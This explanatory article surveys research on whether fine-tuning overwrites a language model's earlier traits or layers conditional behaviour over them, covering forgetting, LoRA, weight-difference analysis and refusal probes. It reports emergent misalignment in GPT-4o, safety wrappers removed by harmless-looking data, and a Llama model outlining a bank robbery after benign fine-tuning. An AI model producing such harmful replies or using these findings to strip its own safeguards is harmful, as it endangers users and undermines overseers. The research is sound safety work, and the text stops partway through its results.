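# Does fine-tuning overwrite a language model's earlier values or add conditional behaviour on top of them?

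## What are the two accounts of fine-tuning, and how do their predictions differ?

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller, narrower set of examples. Companies use it to make a general model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, write in a house style or work in a specialised field such as medicine. A few thousand examples, and sometimes a few dozen, are enough to change how a model answers. It is harder to establish what happens to the model's earlier traits. A trait is a stable behavioural tendency instilled by training, such as honesty, refusing harmful requests or speaking in a particular manner. On the overwriting account, fine-tuning changes or destroys the internal machinery behind an earlier trait. On the compartmentalized account, fine-tuning leaves that machinery intact and adds behaviour on top of it that applies in some contexts.

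Old behaviour often returns after little further training, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning erased whatever produced it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data leads to broad bad behaviour, is called emergent misalignment. Undoing it took 35 training steps on secure code, about 120 examples. The same number of steps on an unrelated subject, correct health advice, left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related pattern in models trained first towards a target such as safety and then on reversed or unrelated data. These models quickly fell back to their starting level, regardless of how long the first stage lasted.

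Some of this ease may be an artefact of answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a 14-billion-parameter model misaligned by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice, and found that 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid reversal disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths.

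### Training stages and model internals

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the result to an author who can voice many characters, because continuing a speech or forum thread well requires some model of the speaker. Alignment training then turns this general predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training raises the probability of those that people or an automatic scorer rate highly. Downstream fine-tuning is further training of an already aligned model on a smaller, narrower dataset, often by a customer rather than the original developer.

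Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that stay the same whatever the input. Activations are the numbers the model computes afresh for each piece of text. Fine-tuning directly changes only the weights, but what researchers mean by "recognising a harmful request" is mostly a pattern in the activations. A pattern that encodes something about the input is called a representation. Today's models are transformers, which are stacks of several dozen layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Early layers build up a description of the text in this stream, and late layers use it to choose the next word. The late computation that turns representations into output is called output routing, and a change there can alter behaviour while leaving the earlier computation unchanged.

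Many fine-tuning runs leave the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes them and trains a small addition. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix holds 16 million numbers, while the thinnest possible pair holds 8,000. Such adapters are usually under 1% of a model's parameters, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026).

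### Origins of the question

The overwriting account is the older of the two. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit, and then on the 17 that add two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within one to five rounds of the new sums, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later they were at 1%, and after fifteen rounds the network got none right. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, while people who learn one list of word pairs and then a second forget the first gradually. French attributes the network's forgetting to its use of a single set of weights to store everything, so that learning something new changes the weights the old knowledge depends on. Language models also store everything in a single set of weights.

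Even in that literature, networks sometimes retained more than they appeared to. Hetherington and Seidenberg used a measure from nineteenth-century memory research, the time needed to relearn material that seemed forgotten. Networks often relearned it very quickly, though later work found more thorough forgetting in some cases. French's workshop summary, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, also reports Hetherington's finding that prior training on similar material virtually eliminated the interference, because the network then encoded new items with less overlap. Modern language models have had far more prior training than any of these networks, which is one reason to doubt that the 1989 result applies to them unchanged.

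The other account came from research on alignment training. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained model of 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 curated examples. Human judges rated its replies as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The researchers drew from this the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users.

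Critics point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more training than this, and that words like "knowledge" and "format" were never precisely defined. Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer a stricter version of the hypothesis. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and compare that length with and without access to the model's weights. In this version, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once the pretrained model is available. On some tasks, the researchers reached strong scores with programs of 151 kilobytes.

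Kotha and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to forgetting. A fine-tuned model that fails at an old task may still have the skill but misidentify the task in the prompt. On this view, fine-tuning changes which task the model infers, and a prompt that reverses this change should recover the skill.

### The accounts as formulas

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, set the two accounts up as rivals: either training builds new machinery that displaces the earlier computation, or it mostly steers inputs towards machinery that was there already. The second idea has a simple behavioural form. Write p(y|x) for the probability that a model gives reply y to input x, where x includes any system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The compartmentalized account is then

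p_ft(y|x) = (1 − g(x)) · p_old(y|x) + g(x) · p_new(y|x)

Here p_ft is the fine-tuned model, p_old is the model before fine-tuning, and p_new is the behaviour learned from the new data. The gate, g(x), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the new behaviour on input x. If g is high for inputs that resemble the training data and low elsewhere, the new behaviour shows context gating, meaning that whether it appears depends on features of the input. The pure overwriting account has no first term. After fine-tuning there is one policy for all inputs, and only new training can bring p_old back.

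Earlier work has used mixtures of this kind. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats a pretrained model's next utterance as a mixture over the many implicit authors it might be imitating. Marks and colleagues describe fine-tuning as giving more weight to some hypotheses about the assistant's character and less to others.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that a model refused 95% of harmful requests before downstream fine-tuning, and that the new data teach a style that refuses 5%. On prompts in the format of the training data, g is 0.9, so the refusal rate is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 5%, or 14%. On prompts in other formats, g is 0.1, so the rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5%, or 86%. A tester would therefore report that fine-tuning had nearly eliminated the trait if they used only the training format, but that it had modestly weakened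 the trait if they used only ordinary chat.

If g is 0.9 on every input, the model refuses 14% of the time throughout. Its earlier behaviour looks overwritten, even though p_old is intact by construction. Lowering g to 0.1 would restore 86% refusal without teaching the model anything about harm. But a model with no gate and a single new policy could also produce the same 14% rate on every input, so refusal rates alone cannot distinguish the two models, however many a tester collects.

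In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to accept harmful requests, with no system prompt in the training data. Acceptance without a system prompt rose from 0% to 100%, but fell to 26.2% when the researchers added a system prompt telling the model to refuse such requests. If p_old accepts nothing and p_new accepts everything, the formula fits these results with a gate of 1 without the system prompt and about 0.26 with it. But a thoroughly rewritten model that could still follow instructions would also refuse more often when told to refuse. The drop shows that context matters, but not whether the original refusal mechanism caused it.

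### Gating and intactness are separate claims

The compartmentalized account makes two claims that writers often conflate, though either can be true without the other. The first is that the new behaviour is context-gated, so g varies with the input. The second is that the old representations are intact, so the model could still produce p_old.

| | Old representations intact | Old representations damaged |
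|---|---|---|
| **New behaviour only in some contexts** | The old trait shows outside the training context and could return inside it. This is the full compartmentalized account. | The new behaviour stays in its context, but elsewhere the old trait is weak or erratic. |
| **New behaviour in all contexts** | The old trait disappears from every output although the model could still produce it. | The old trait is gone everywhere and the model must learn it again. This is the full overwriting account. |

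The lower-left cell is complete suppression, where the behaviour disappears from the output but the representations behind it remain. This is easy to mistake for overwriting. The upper-right cell gets less attention but is also realistic. For example, a model fine-tuned on legal summaries might keep its ordinary manner in conversation but refuse harmful requests less reliably there, because training damaged something the model relied on in both contexts.

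Whether a capability stays intact after fine-tuning depends on how "intact" is defined. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) count a model as having a capability if a linear readout at some layer gives the right result, whatever the model finally outputs. This standard is fairly weak, because the model's later layers may be unable to use that result. Under a stronger standard, those layers would also have to be able to turn the representation into the old behaviour. Jain and colleagues distinguish three things fine-tuning might do to a capability: cover it with a thin transformation, delete it, or amplify the use of a different capability. Their experiments on small models mostly supported the first possibility, and they call the thin transformation a wrapper.

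Amplification complicates the formula because p_new may describe behaviour the model could already produce. OpenAI's researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that was more active after the bad fine-tuning. Turning this feature up or down raised or lowered misaligned behaviour. In pretraining text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning on insecure code had apparently strengthened a character that the model could already portray.

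### What each account predicts

Linear probes and activation patching are two of the tests that separate the accounts. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's internal activity. Activation patching replaces a model's internal activity with activity from another run or another model to see how the output changes. In the form most relevant to fine-tuning, researchers run the old and fine-tuned models on the same prompt, copy the old model's residual stream into the fine-tuned model at some layer, and let the remaining fine-tuned layers finish the reply.

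| Test | Overwriting account | Compartmentalized account |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in other contexts | The old trait is missing or degraded in every context | The old trait reappears as prompts move away from the training data |
| Linear probes | A probe fitted to the old model fails on the fine-tuned one | The same probe keeps working |
| Activation patching | Old activations lead to the new behaviour or to broken text | Old activations lead to fluent old behaviour |
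| Weight changes | Changes reach the components that computed the trait | Changes leave those components working |
| Longer training | Representations fade together with the behaviour | Behaviour changes early and representations persist |
| Recovery of a lost trait | About as much training as the first time | Much less training, or merely a different prompt |

Some of these rows distinguish the two accounts better than others. The size of the weight change is probably the least useful, because even a small change can destroy earlier learning. French's review describes "weight cliffs", regions of weight space where a short move does this. LoRA doesn't settle the question either. Detaching the adapter restores the old model exactly, but this is true by construction and doesn't show whether the old computation still runs with the adapter attached. The fact that adaptation needs only kilobytes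 of information doesn't help much, since breaking a mechanism can take even less information than masking it.

Patching is stronger evidence because it intervenes on the computation. If activations from the old model make the fine-tuned model produce fluent old behaviour, this shows only that its later layers can still process the old representation. Its own early layers may have lost the ability to produce that representation. Sharma and Trivedi warn that if old activations at layer 15 reverse a behaviour, fine-tuning may have made the change in layers 1 to 15, or the later layers may carry part of the change but be unable to override the activations they receive. To tell these apart, a researcher also has to patch fine-tuned activations into the old model and see whether they produce the new behaviour.

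In the row on longer training, each account's prediction may hold at a different time. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that avoided some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules, but their representations of the rules began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training. The researchers attribute this later loss to representational drift, a gradual change in internal representations as training continues. A study would therefore find a compartmentalized model if it stopped early and an overwritten one if it ran long enough.

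### The same argument applied to alignment

If downstream fine-tuning only covers the aligned model, alignment training may only cover the pretrained one. Nothing in the compartmentalized account gives alignment a privileged place as the "real" layer underneath. In the formula, p_old is then itself a mixture, with its own gate h(x):

p_old(y|x) = (1 − h(x)) · p_pre(y|x) + h(x) · p_aligned(y|x)

This means a trait can be lost in a second way. Suppose that the pretrained behaviour never refuses, the aligned behaviour always refuses, and h is 0.95, so the model refuses 95% of harmful requests, as in the earlier example. Downstream fine-tuning could reduce that to 14% by adding a new compliant behaviour on top, or by lowering h to 0.14, which adds nothing and lets more of the pretrained compliance through. Jain and colleagues warn of this second route when they write that a practitioner can accidentally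 remove a safety wrapper with data that seem unrelated to safety. Both routes would produce the same outputs, but they differ in the prospects for recovery. If fine-tuning added a new behaviour, refusal remains beneath it and may return when the new behaviour weakens. If fine-tuning lowered h, it exposed compliance that predates refusal, and weakening alignment further exposes more of it.

There is decent evidence that pretrained behaviour can be recovered after alignment. Sharma and Trivedi fed activations from pretrained models into their aligned counterparts at a single intermediate layer, using six pairs of models. The aligned models moved back towards pretrained behaviour, including compliance with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues observe that tools for reading features in a pretrained model usually still work after alignment, which is what we would expect if alignment mostly selects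 and refines a character that the model could already simulate. They add that some representations arise in post-training, the stage that includes alignment. Reused features may also be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would overstate how much is reused.

Another argument comes from Ji and colleagues, who model training as compression. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the consequence: there is so much more pretraining text than alignment data that its influence on the model's behaviour is orders of magnitude greater. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, training a model away from alignment consistently reached a lower loss than training towards it. Models that had seen more aligned data behaved better at first, then deteriorated faster when trained on bad data. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity. It predicts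 a return to pretrained behaviour, whereas the misaligned GPT-4o returned to aligned behaviour. The two results are compatible because the GPT-4o researchers trained on good examples, but a claim that old behaviour returns should specify which behaviour and under what training.

The symmetry may also weaken as alignment training grows. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a pretrained model needed long programs, in some cases gigabytes, to score well on their tasks, and that post-training cut the required length by several orders of magnitude. Post-training therefore made the knowledge much easier to access, even if it was there beforehand. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short companion page to the essay by Marks and colleagues, suggests that longer and more intensive post-training may make models less like the characters they learned in pretraining, and notes that the scale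 of post-training rose substantially during 2025. Most experiments on the two accounts use small open models with fairly light fine-tuning, so they may provide little evidence about the effects of heavier training.

### Two cautions about evidence

A probe that reads a property from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on a probe that reads truth and falsehood in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with the model under instructions to answer deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of separate features and ranked these twice, by how heavily the probe relied on each and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top features on the two lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers. Removing an equal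 number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap, which was widest in Qwen3 14B. Researchers could read category relations from that model's activations fairly well, but the directions they found had only weak control over its predictions.

The mismatch also occurs in reverse. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that some middle-layer activity influenced the count although probes could barely read the count from it. The count was easy to read from final-layer activity at the same positions, but that activity had no influence on it. So a probe can work on a fine-tuned model even if the trait no longer affects behaviour, and can fail even if the trait survives in another form. For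 the compartmentalized account, probes can establish that information remains, but interventions such as patching are needed to test whether that information could still produce the old behaviour.

If a model loses its refusals and regains them after a hundred examples, that alone doesn't show that they were there all along. A capable pretrained model learns to refuse quickly even if it has never refused before, so the speed of relearning has to be compared with how fast such a model learns. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model with no earlier alignment on 1,000 examples, only 13 of which demonstrated a refusal or partial refusal. The model then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

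The relevant measure is therefore the relearning advantage, which is how much less training a model needs to regain a lost trait than a matched model needs to learn it for the first time. Research on unlearning, which tries to delete chosen material from a model, already uses this kind of control. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares an unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the material. *UNO* (2025) ran such a comparison on image generators, giving each model 20 examples of the forgotten category and 50 training steps. Compared with the model that had never seen the category, every unlearned model recovered more on a dataset of celebrity faces and less on handwritten digits.

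## Where in the weights does fine-tuning make its changes?

Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning should show whether training changed the components behind an old trait or left them working. This is hard in a large model because researchers rarely know which weights produce which trait. The experiments that introduced the wrapper avoided this problem by using small models with known skills.

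### The counting experiments

Jain and colleagues divide each input into an identifier, which specifies the task, and the data for that task. Their linear-readout test for a capability C applies only over a stated range of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add only numbers that fit in 8 bits. Fine-tuning may produce g∘C, where the model computes C and then applies a function g to the result. g is a wrapper if the researchers can trace it to specific components, typically neurons or layers in the second half of the network.

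Suppose a model can count the a's in a string, and a developer fine-tunes it to count b's, using only strings with exactly 2 more b's than a's. The model could learn to count b's, or it could keep counting a's and add 2. Both methods give the right answer for every training string. If the model adds 2, it still uses its old skill, and removing the "+2" would bring back the count of a's. Someone who tested it only on strings like the training data would wrongly think it had replaced that skill with a new one, since it correctly answers 5 for a string with 3 a's and 5 b's. For a string with 3 a's and 9 b's, it would answer 5 instead of 9.

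Jain and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on two types of model. They built some with Tracr, a tool that compiles a hand-written program directly into transformer weights, so they knew exactly how these models counted. They trained others to count using strings generated by an artificial grammar. For the grammar-trained models, the b's outnumbered the a's by 1 in none, some or all of the fine-tuning strings. The researchers also varied the share of counting questions in pretraining that were about b's (0.1%, 10% or 30%). They set the fine-tuning learning rate, which controls the size of each training adjustment, to either a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining rate.

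Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining tended to take the shortcut and did well only on test strings with the same offset. Models with more practice learned to count b's properly, provided some training strings broke the pattern.

To look for a wrapper in the models with little practice, the researchers searched for neurons whose removal improved the counting of a's. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and damaged its ability to count b's. The search used examples of the old task, so it could have taught the model something, but deleting so few neurons is unlikely to have created the ability to count a's from scratch. Linear probes could also still recover the number of a's at about the same layers as before. They did worse only when the learning rate was higher and b's had been rare in pretraining. Compiled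 models mostly kept attending to the a's after fine-tuning on b's. Their attention shifted only when the learning rate was higher and the training data lacked the offset.

The last test was reverse fine-tuning, which trains the model on its old task again. The models had first been fine-tuned for 10,000 steps to count b's. Those that had often counted b's in pretraining relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely counted b's took about 3,000. A control model that started out able to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Prior experience therefore helped in both cases, but it saved only about a third of the training when b's had been rare in pretraining.

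Jain and colleagues repeated the test on small models that write children's stories, fine-tuning them to stop including plot twists. One method cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the share was 31% in the control and 44% or 56% in the fine-tuned models, depending on the learning rate used in the earlier fine-tuning. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up.

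These results favour the compartmentalized account when fine-tuning is light, but the counting task was designed to make a wrapper easy to learn. The model could fit the data by adding a constant to a count it already computed, which is a tiny change. Other kinds of fine-tuning may offer no such shortcut. The weaker probe results at the higher learning rate suggest that heavier training begins to damage the old skill.

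### Size, rank and sparsity

For models too large to take apart in this way, researchers often start from the weight difference,

Δθ = θ_ft − θ_old

where θ_old is the full set of weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft the full set afterwards. For each weight matrix W in the model, the difference is another matrix, Δ. Its size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Its sparsity is the share of entries that are zero, meaning weights that did not change.

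Rank is less intuitive. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which detects one direction in the input, multiplies it by a strength and writes the result along one direction in the output. The strengths are called singular values, and the rank is the number of pieces whose strength is above zero. Two 4 by 4 updates show how far these measures can diverge:

| Update | Weights changed | Size | Singular values | Rank |
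|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every position | 16 of 16 | 4 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 4 of 16 | 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 |

The update full of 1s changes every weight, but it has no effect on inputs whose entries sum to zero, such as (1, −1, 0, 0). The diagonal update changes only a quarter of the weights, yet it always adds twice the input to the output. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to how much of a model's behaviour has changed.

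### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) compared medical models with the general models they came from, in the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families. The weights were very similar, and largely the same neurons were active on medical text. In the Llama family, activity patterns diverged sharply only in the final layers, where a wrapper around the earlier behaviour might be expected. Fine-tuning added new directions mostly in the MLP layers, which process each token position separately. In the attention layers, which move information between positions, it mainly amplified existing directions.

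Where the weights change also depends on the task. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues, 2026) tracked updates to the MLP weights of Gemma3-1B during full fine-tuning. High-rank changes clustered in the early layers when the model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in the middle and late layers when it learned translation. When it learned mathematical reasoning, they appeared in nearly every layer.

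Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that low-rank adapters often create "intruder dimensions", which are singular directions of the fine-tuned matrix that are nearly perpendicular to every singular direction of the original. Many are among the fine-tuned matrix's strongest directions. Full fine-tuning produced almost none among the ten strongest, and instead slightly adjusted the existing directions.

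Intruder dimensions also seem to cause forgetting. In a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, reducing the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength removed a third of the damage to general text prediction and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. The recovery required no training, so some of the old ability must still have been present beneath the added component, as the compartmentalized account predicts. However, the experiment measured general text prediction, not a trait such as refusal.

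Shuttleworth and colleagues found that adapters usually cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning after a single task. But when they trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks in a row and merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next task, intruder dimensions accumulated and the model lost its earlier skills faster than a fully fine-tuned one.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain why adapters create these directions when full fine-tuning doesn't. They calculate how strong a single piece of an update must be before it becomes a new dominant direction, or intruder. Full fine-tuning spread its update over roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B, so even the strongest piece was 100 to 200 times below the threshold. An adapter concentrates a comparable update in far fewer directions. With the same training recipe, intruders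 appeared in 91% of the matrices in Mistral-7B, 8–17% in Qwen and Llama, and none in OLMo-2.

As in the counting experiments, the results depended heavily on the learning rate. Halving it reduced the share of Mistral matrices above the threshold from 91% to 27%. It also cut the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 4.71 to 1.12.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning appears to change far fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training with seven algorithms, several of which train on human preferences. Training left between 68.5% and 96% of weights unchanged, compared with 6–15% for supervised fine-tuning. The changes were spread across nearly all the weight matrices and had more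 than 99% of the maximum possible rank, much like the diagonal update in the table above. *GeoRA* (2026) makes the same point with random matrices, where setting most of the entries to zero barely alters the spread of singular values.

Some of this sparsity is a rounding effect. Models are usually trained and stored in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. Using a measure suited to this format, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found in *The Path Not Taken* (2025) that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged. When they raised the learning rate enough for small changes to register, most of the sparsity disappeared. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of weights that change also grows as training continues.

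Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ more reliably in how they affect the singular directions of the original weight matrices. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely moved the strongest of these directions, whereas supervised fine-tuning rotated them substantially. Models trained on human preferences showed the same stability, so the result probably applies to some alignment training as well as to mathematics and coding.

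Although these updates have nearly full rank, a single rank-one component of each can produce most of the intended effect. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest component of each matrix's update and scaled it up to the size of the full update. On average, this reproduced about 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance. Supervised updates were 10 to 100 times larger and needed many more components.

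The weaker pieces may still matter for other traits. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, discarded them from five models and tested safety, general knowledge and instruction following. Safety scores fell by about four points in four of the models. The cause is unclear because the researchers also enlarged the strongest piece, which could itself have lowered the scores. The safety score rose from 45 to 66 in the fifth model, the only one whose training had also included supervised stages. The weaker pieces of a supervised update may therefore do more harm than good.

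### Trimming the weight difference

Abro and Tahir (2026) built a repair method on that idea in *Spectral Unforgetting*. They argue that supervised fine-tuning makes a few strong changes that encode the new task and many weak ones that resemble random noise. The noise comes from training on small random batches of data, and nothing in the training objective removes it.

The method subtracts the old weights from the new ones and splits each matrix of differences into its singular components. It estimates the noise level from the median singular value and discards every component whose singular value is below a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median. It then adds the remaining components back to the old weights. In one matrix from Llama-3.2-3B, it kept only 30 of 3,072 components. The method requires no data or further training, but it requires a copy of the original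 model.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each, then tested each resulting model on nine unrelated benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points. On average, trimming recovered 81% of the lost performance and kept 97% of the accuracy on the new task. In the worst case, medical training cut Qwen's score on school mathematics problems from 93.0% to 1.1%, and trimming recovered about 88% of the loss.

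Fine-tuning on harmless data had also changed how often the models refused the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test:

| Model and fine-tuning data | Refusal before | After fine-tuning | After trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, pronoun puzzles | 96.0% | 81.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen, ranking answers | 97.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen, medical questions | 95.0% | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama, pronoun puzzles | 88.0% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
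| Llama, ranking answers | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama, medical questions | 87.5% | 79.0% | 84.0% |

In the four cases where refusal had fallen, trimming recovered between 59% and 100% of the loss. But Qwen refused more often after medical training, and trimming then lowered its refusal rate below the original level.

This is limited evidence that the original machinery is intact, because discarding part of the update restores the old weights along that direction, much as detaching an adapter restores the old model. Averaging the old and new weights recovered 76% of the lost performance. Trimming's main advantage was keeping more of the incidental improvements on other benchmarks, 73% against 56% for averaging. The results show that the new skill and most of the damage lie in different parts of the update, but not that the fine-tuned model could still compute what it had lost. Many small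 disturbances to shared weights could also count as a mild form of overwriting, which someone with the original weights can undo.

In the adapter experiments, weakening strong new directions reduced forgetting, whereas in these fully fine-tuned models, removing the weak ones helped. The location of the harmful changes therefore seems to depend on how the model was trained.

### Adding new parameters

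Developers can also create some compartmentalization by adding new weights and freezing the old ones. Adila and colleagues double the width of a model's MLP layers by copying each neuron and halving the contribution of both the original and the copy, so the enlarged model initially gives exactly the same outputs as before. In the main version, training then changes only the copies.

The researchers used WinoGrande, a test in which the model chooses between two possible meanings of a sentence, to measure what Gemma3-1B retained. After ordinary fine-tuning on translation or on judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell almost to zero. The enlarged models learned the new tasks about as well and kept almost all of their original accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, and the scoring required an exact match, so the models given ordinary fine-tuning had probably stopped answering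 in the expected form, which is closer to suppression than to lost knowledge.

The model's old behaviour can change even when its old weights are frozen, because half of each layer's original output now passes through the trainable copies. The new weights also act on every input, since no gate confines them to the new task. For mathematical reasoning, the researchers got better results by also training some of the original weights, but the model's original accuracy then declined gradually as they enlarged more layers.

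### What a small change can destroy

Simple algebra shows how even a small, low-rank change can destroy an old trait. Suppose that a model represents "this request is harmful" along a single direction v of length 1, and that one weight matrix W passes this signal on to later layers. Consider the update

Δ = −(Wv)vᵀ

where vᵀ measures how much of an input lies along v. For the harm signal itself, the new output is (W + Δ)v = Wv − Wv = 0. For any input perpendicular to v, the output stays exactly as it was. This rank-1 update therefore deletes the signal and affects nothing else. If W is a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix whose singular values are all 1, its size is about 63 and the size of the update is 1, or 1.6% of the original.

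An update of the same size and rank in a later layer could leave the harm signal alone and cancel only its effect on the reply. Size and rank therefore can't show whether an update overwrites part of the refusal mechanism, as the earlier-layer change does, or only suppresses it. Real models probably carry such signals through several layers at once, which would make a trait harder to delete with one small change.

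Xie and Alanwar found that the location of a change can matter a great deal even when its size is fixed, though how much varies from model to model. They strengthened a trained adapter either in layers where they predicted new dominant directions or in layers where they did not, keeping the total size of the change equal. In Mistral-7B, strengthening the first set raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while strengthening the second raised it only to 39. The contrast was much smaller in the other models they tested. In Qwen, perplexity rose by 4.20 in one case and 2.69 in the other, and the ratio in Llama was also about 1.5.

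These tests measured general text prediction, but refusal may depend on quite different directions in the weights. Measuring curvature, which is how sharply a model's performance worsens as its weights move in a given direction, could help identify those directions. A more direct test is whether a model that has stopped refusing still represents harmful requests differently from harmless ones.

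## When a model stops refusing, does it still recognise harmful requests?

Researchers have studied refusal more closely than any other trait, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, how to rob a bank. The model refused at first, but after 200 steps of training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, its reply began with a plan for the robbery. When it was trained for the same number of steps on GSM8K instead, a set of school mathematics problems, it still refused.

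The Alpaca model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but no longer act on the difference. Its activations can help show which.

### Reading harmfulness with a frozen probe

A linear probe gives each request a score, s = w·h + b, where h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, and w and b are learned from labelled examples. Cao and colleagues fitted their probes on each aligned model, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. They then froze the probes and applied them to fine-tuned versions of the same model, using 288 new requests of each kind. A frozen probe works only if the model still encodes harmfulness much as it did before, whereas a newly fitted probe might pick up a pattern that appeared only during fine-tuning.

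The researchers measured how far apart the two groups of scores were, relative to their spread:

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

retention = d′ in the fine-tuned model / d′ in the aligned model

As an invented example, suppose the two means are 6 apart with a spread of 1 in the aligned model, and 3 apart with a spread of 1.2 after fine-tuning. Then d′ falls from 6 to 2.5, and retention is 0.42. The probe would still rank nearly all harmful requests above harmless ones, so ranking accuracy alone would not show most of the change.

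Cao and colleagues took readings at two positions. The first is the last token of the request, where the model has processed everything the user wrote. The second is the last of the few fixed template tokens that chat models receive after the request to mark the start of the assistant's turn. At this position, the model computes the first word of its reply.

### Results from 138 fine-tuned models

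The researchers trained eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. They used LoRA for most runs and updated all the weights in 18. Refusal weakened in 84 of the 138 resulting models, meaning that their compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data caused most of the weakening. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, while mathematics and medical questions rarely did. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K.

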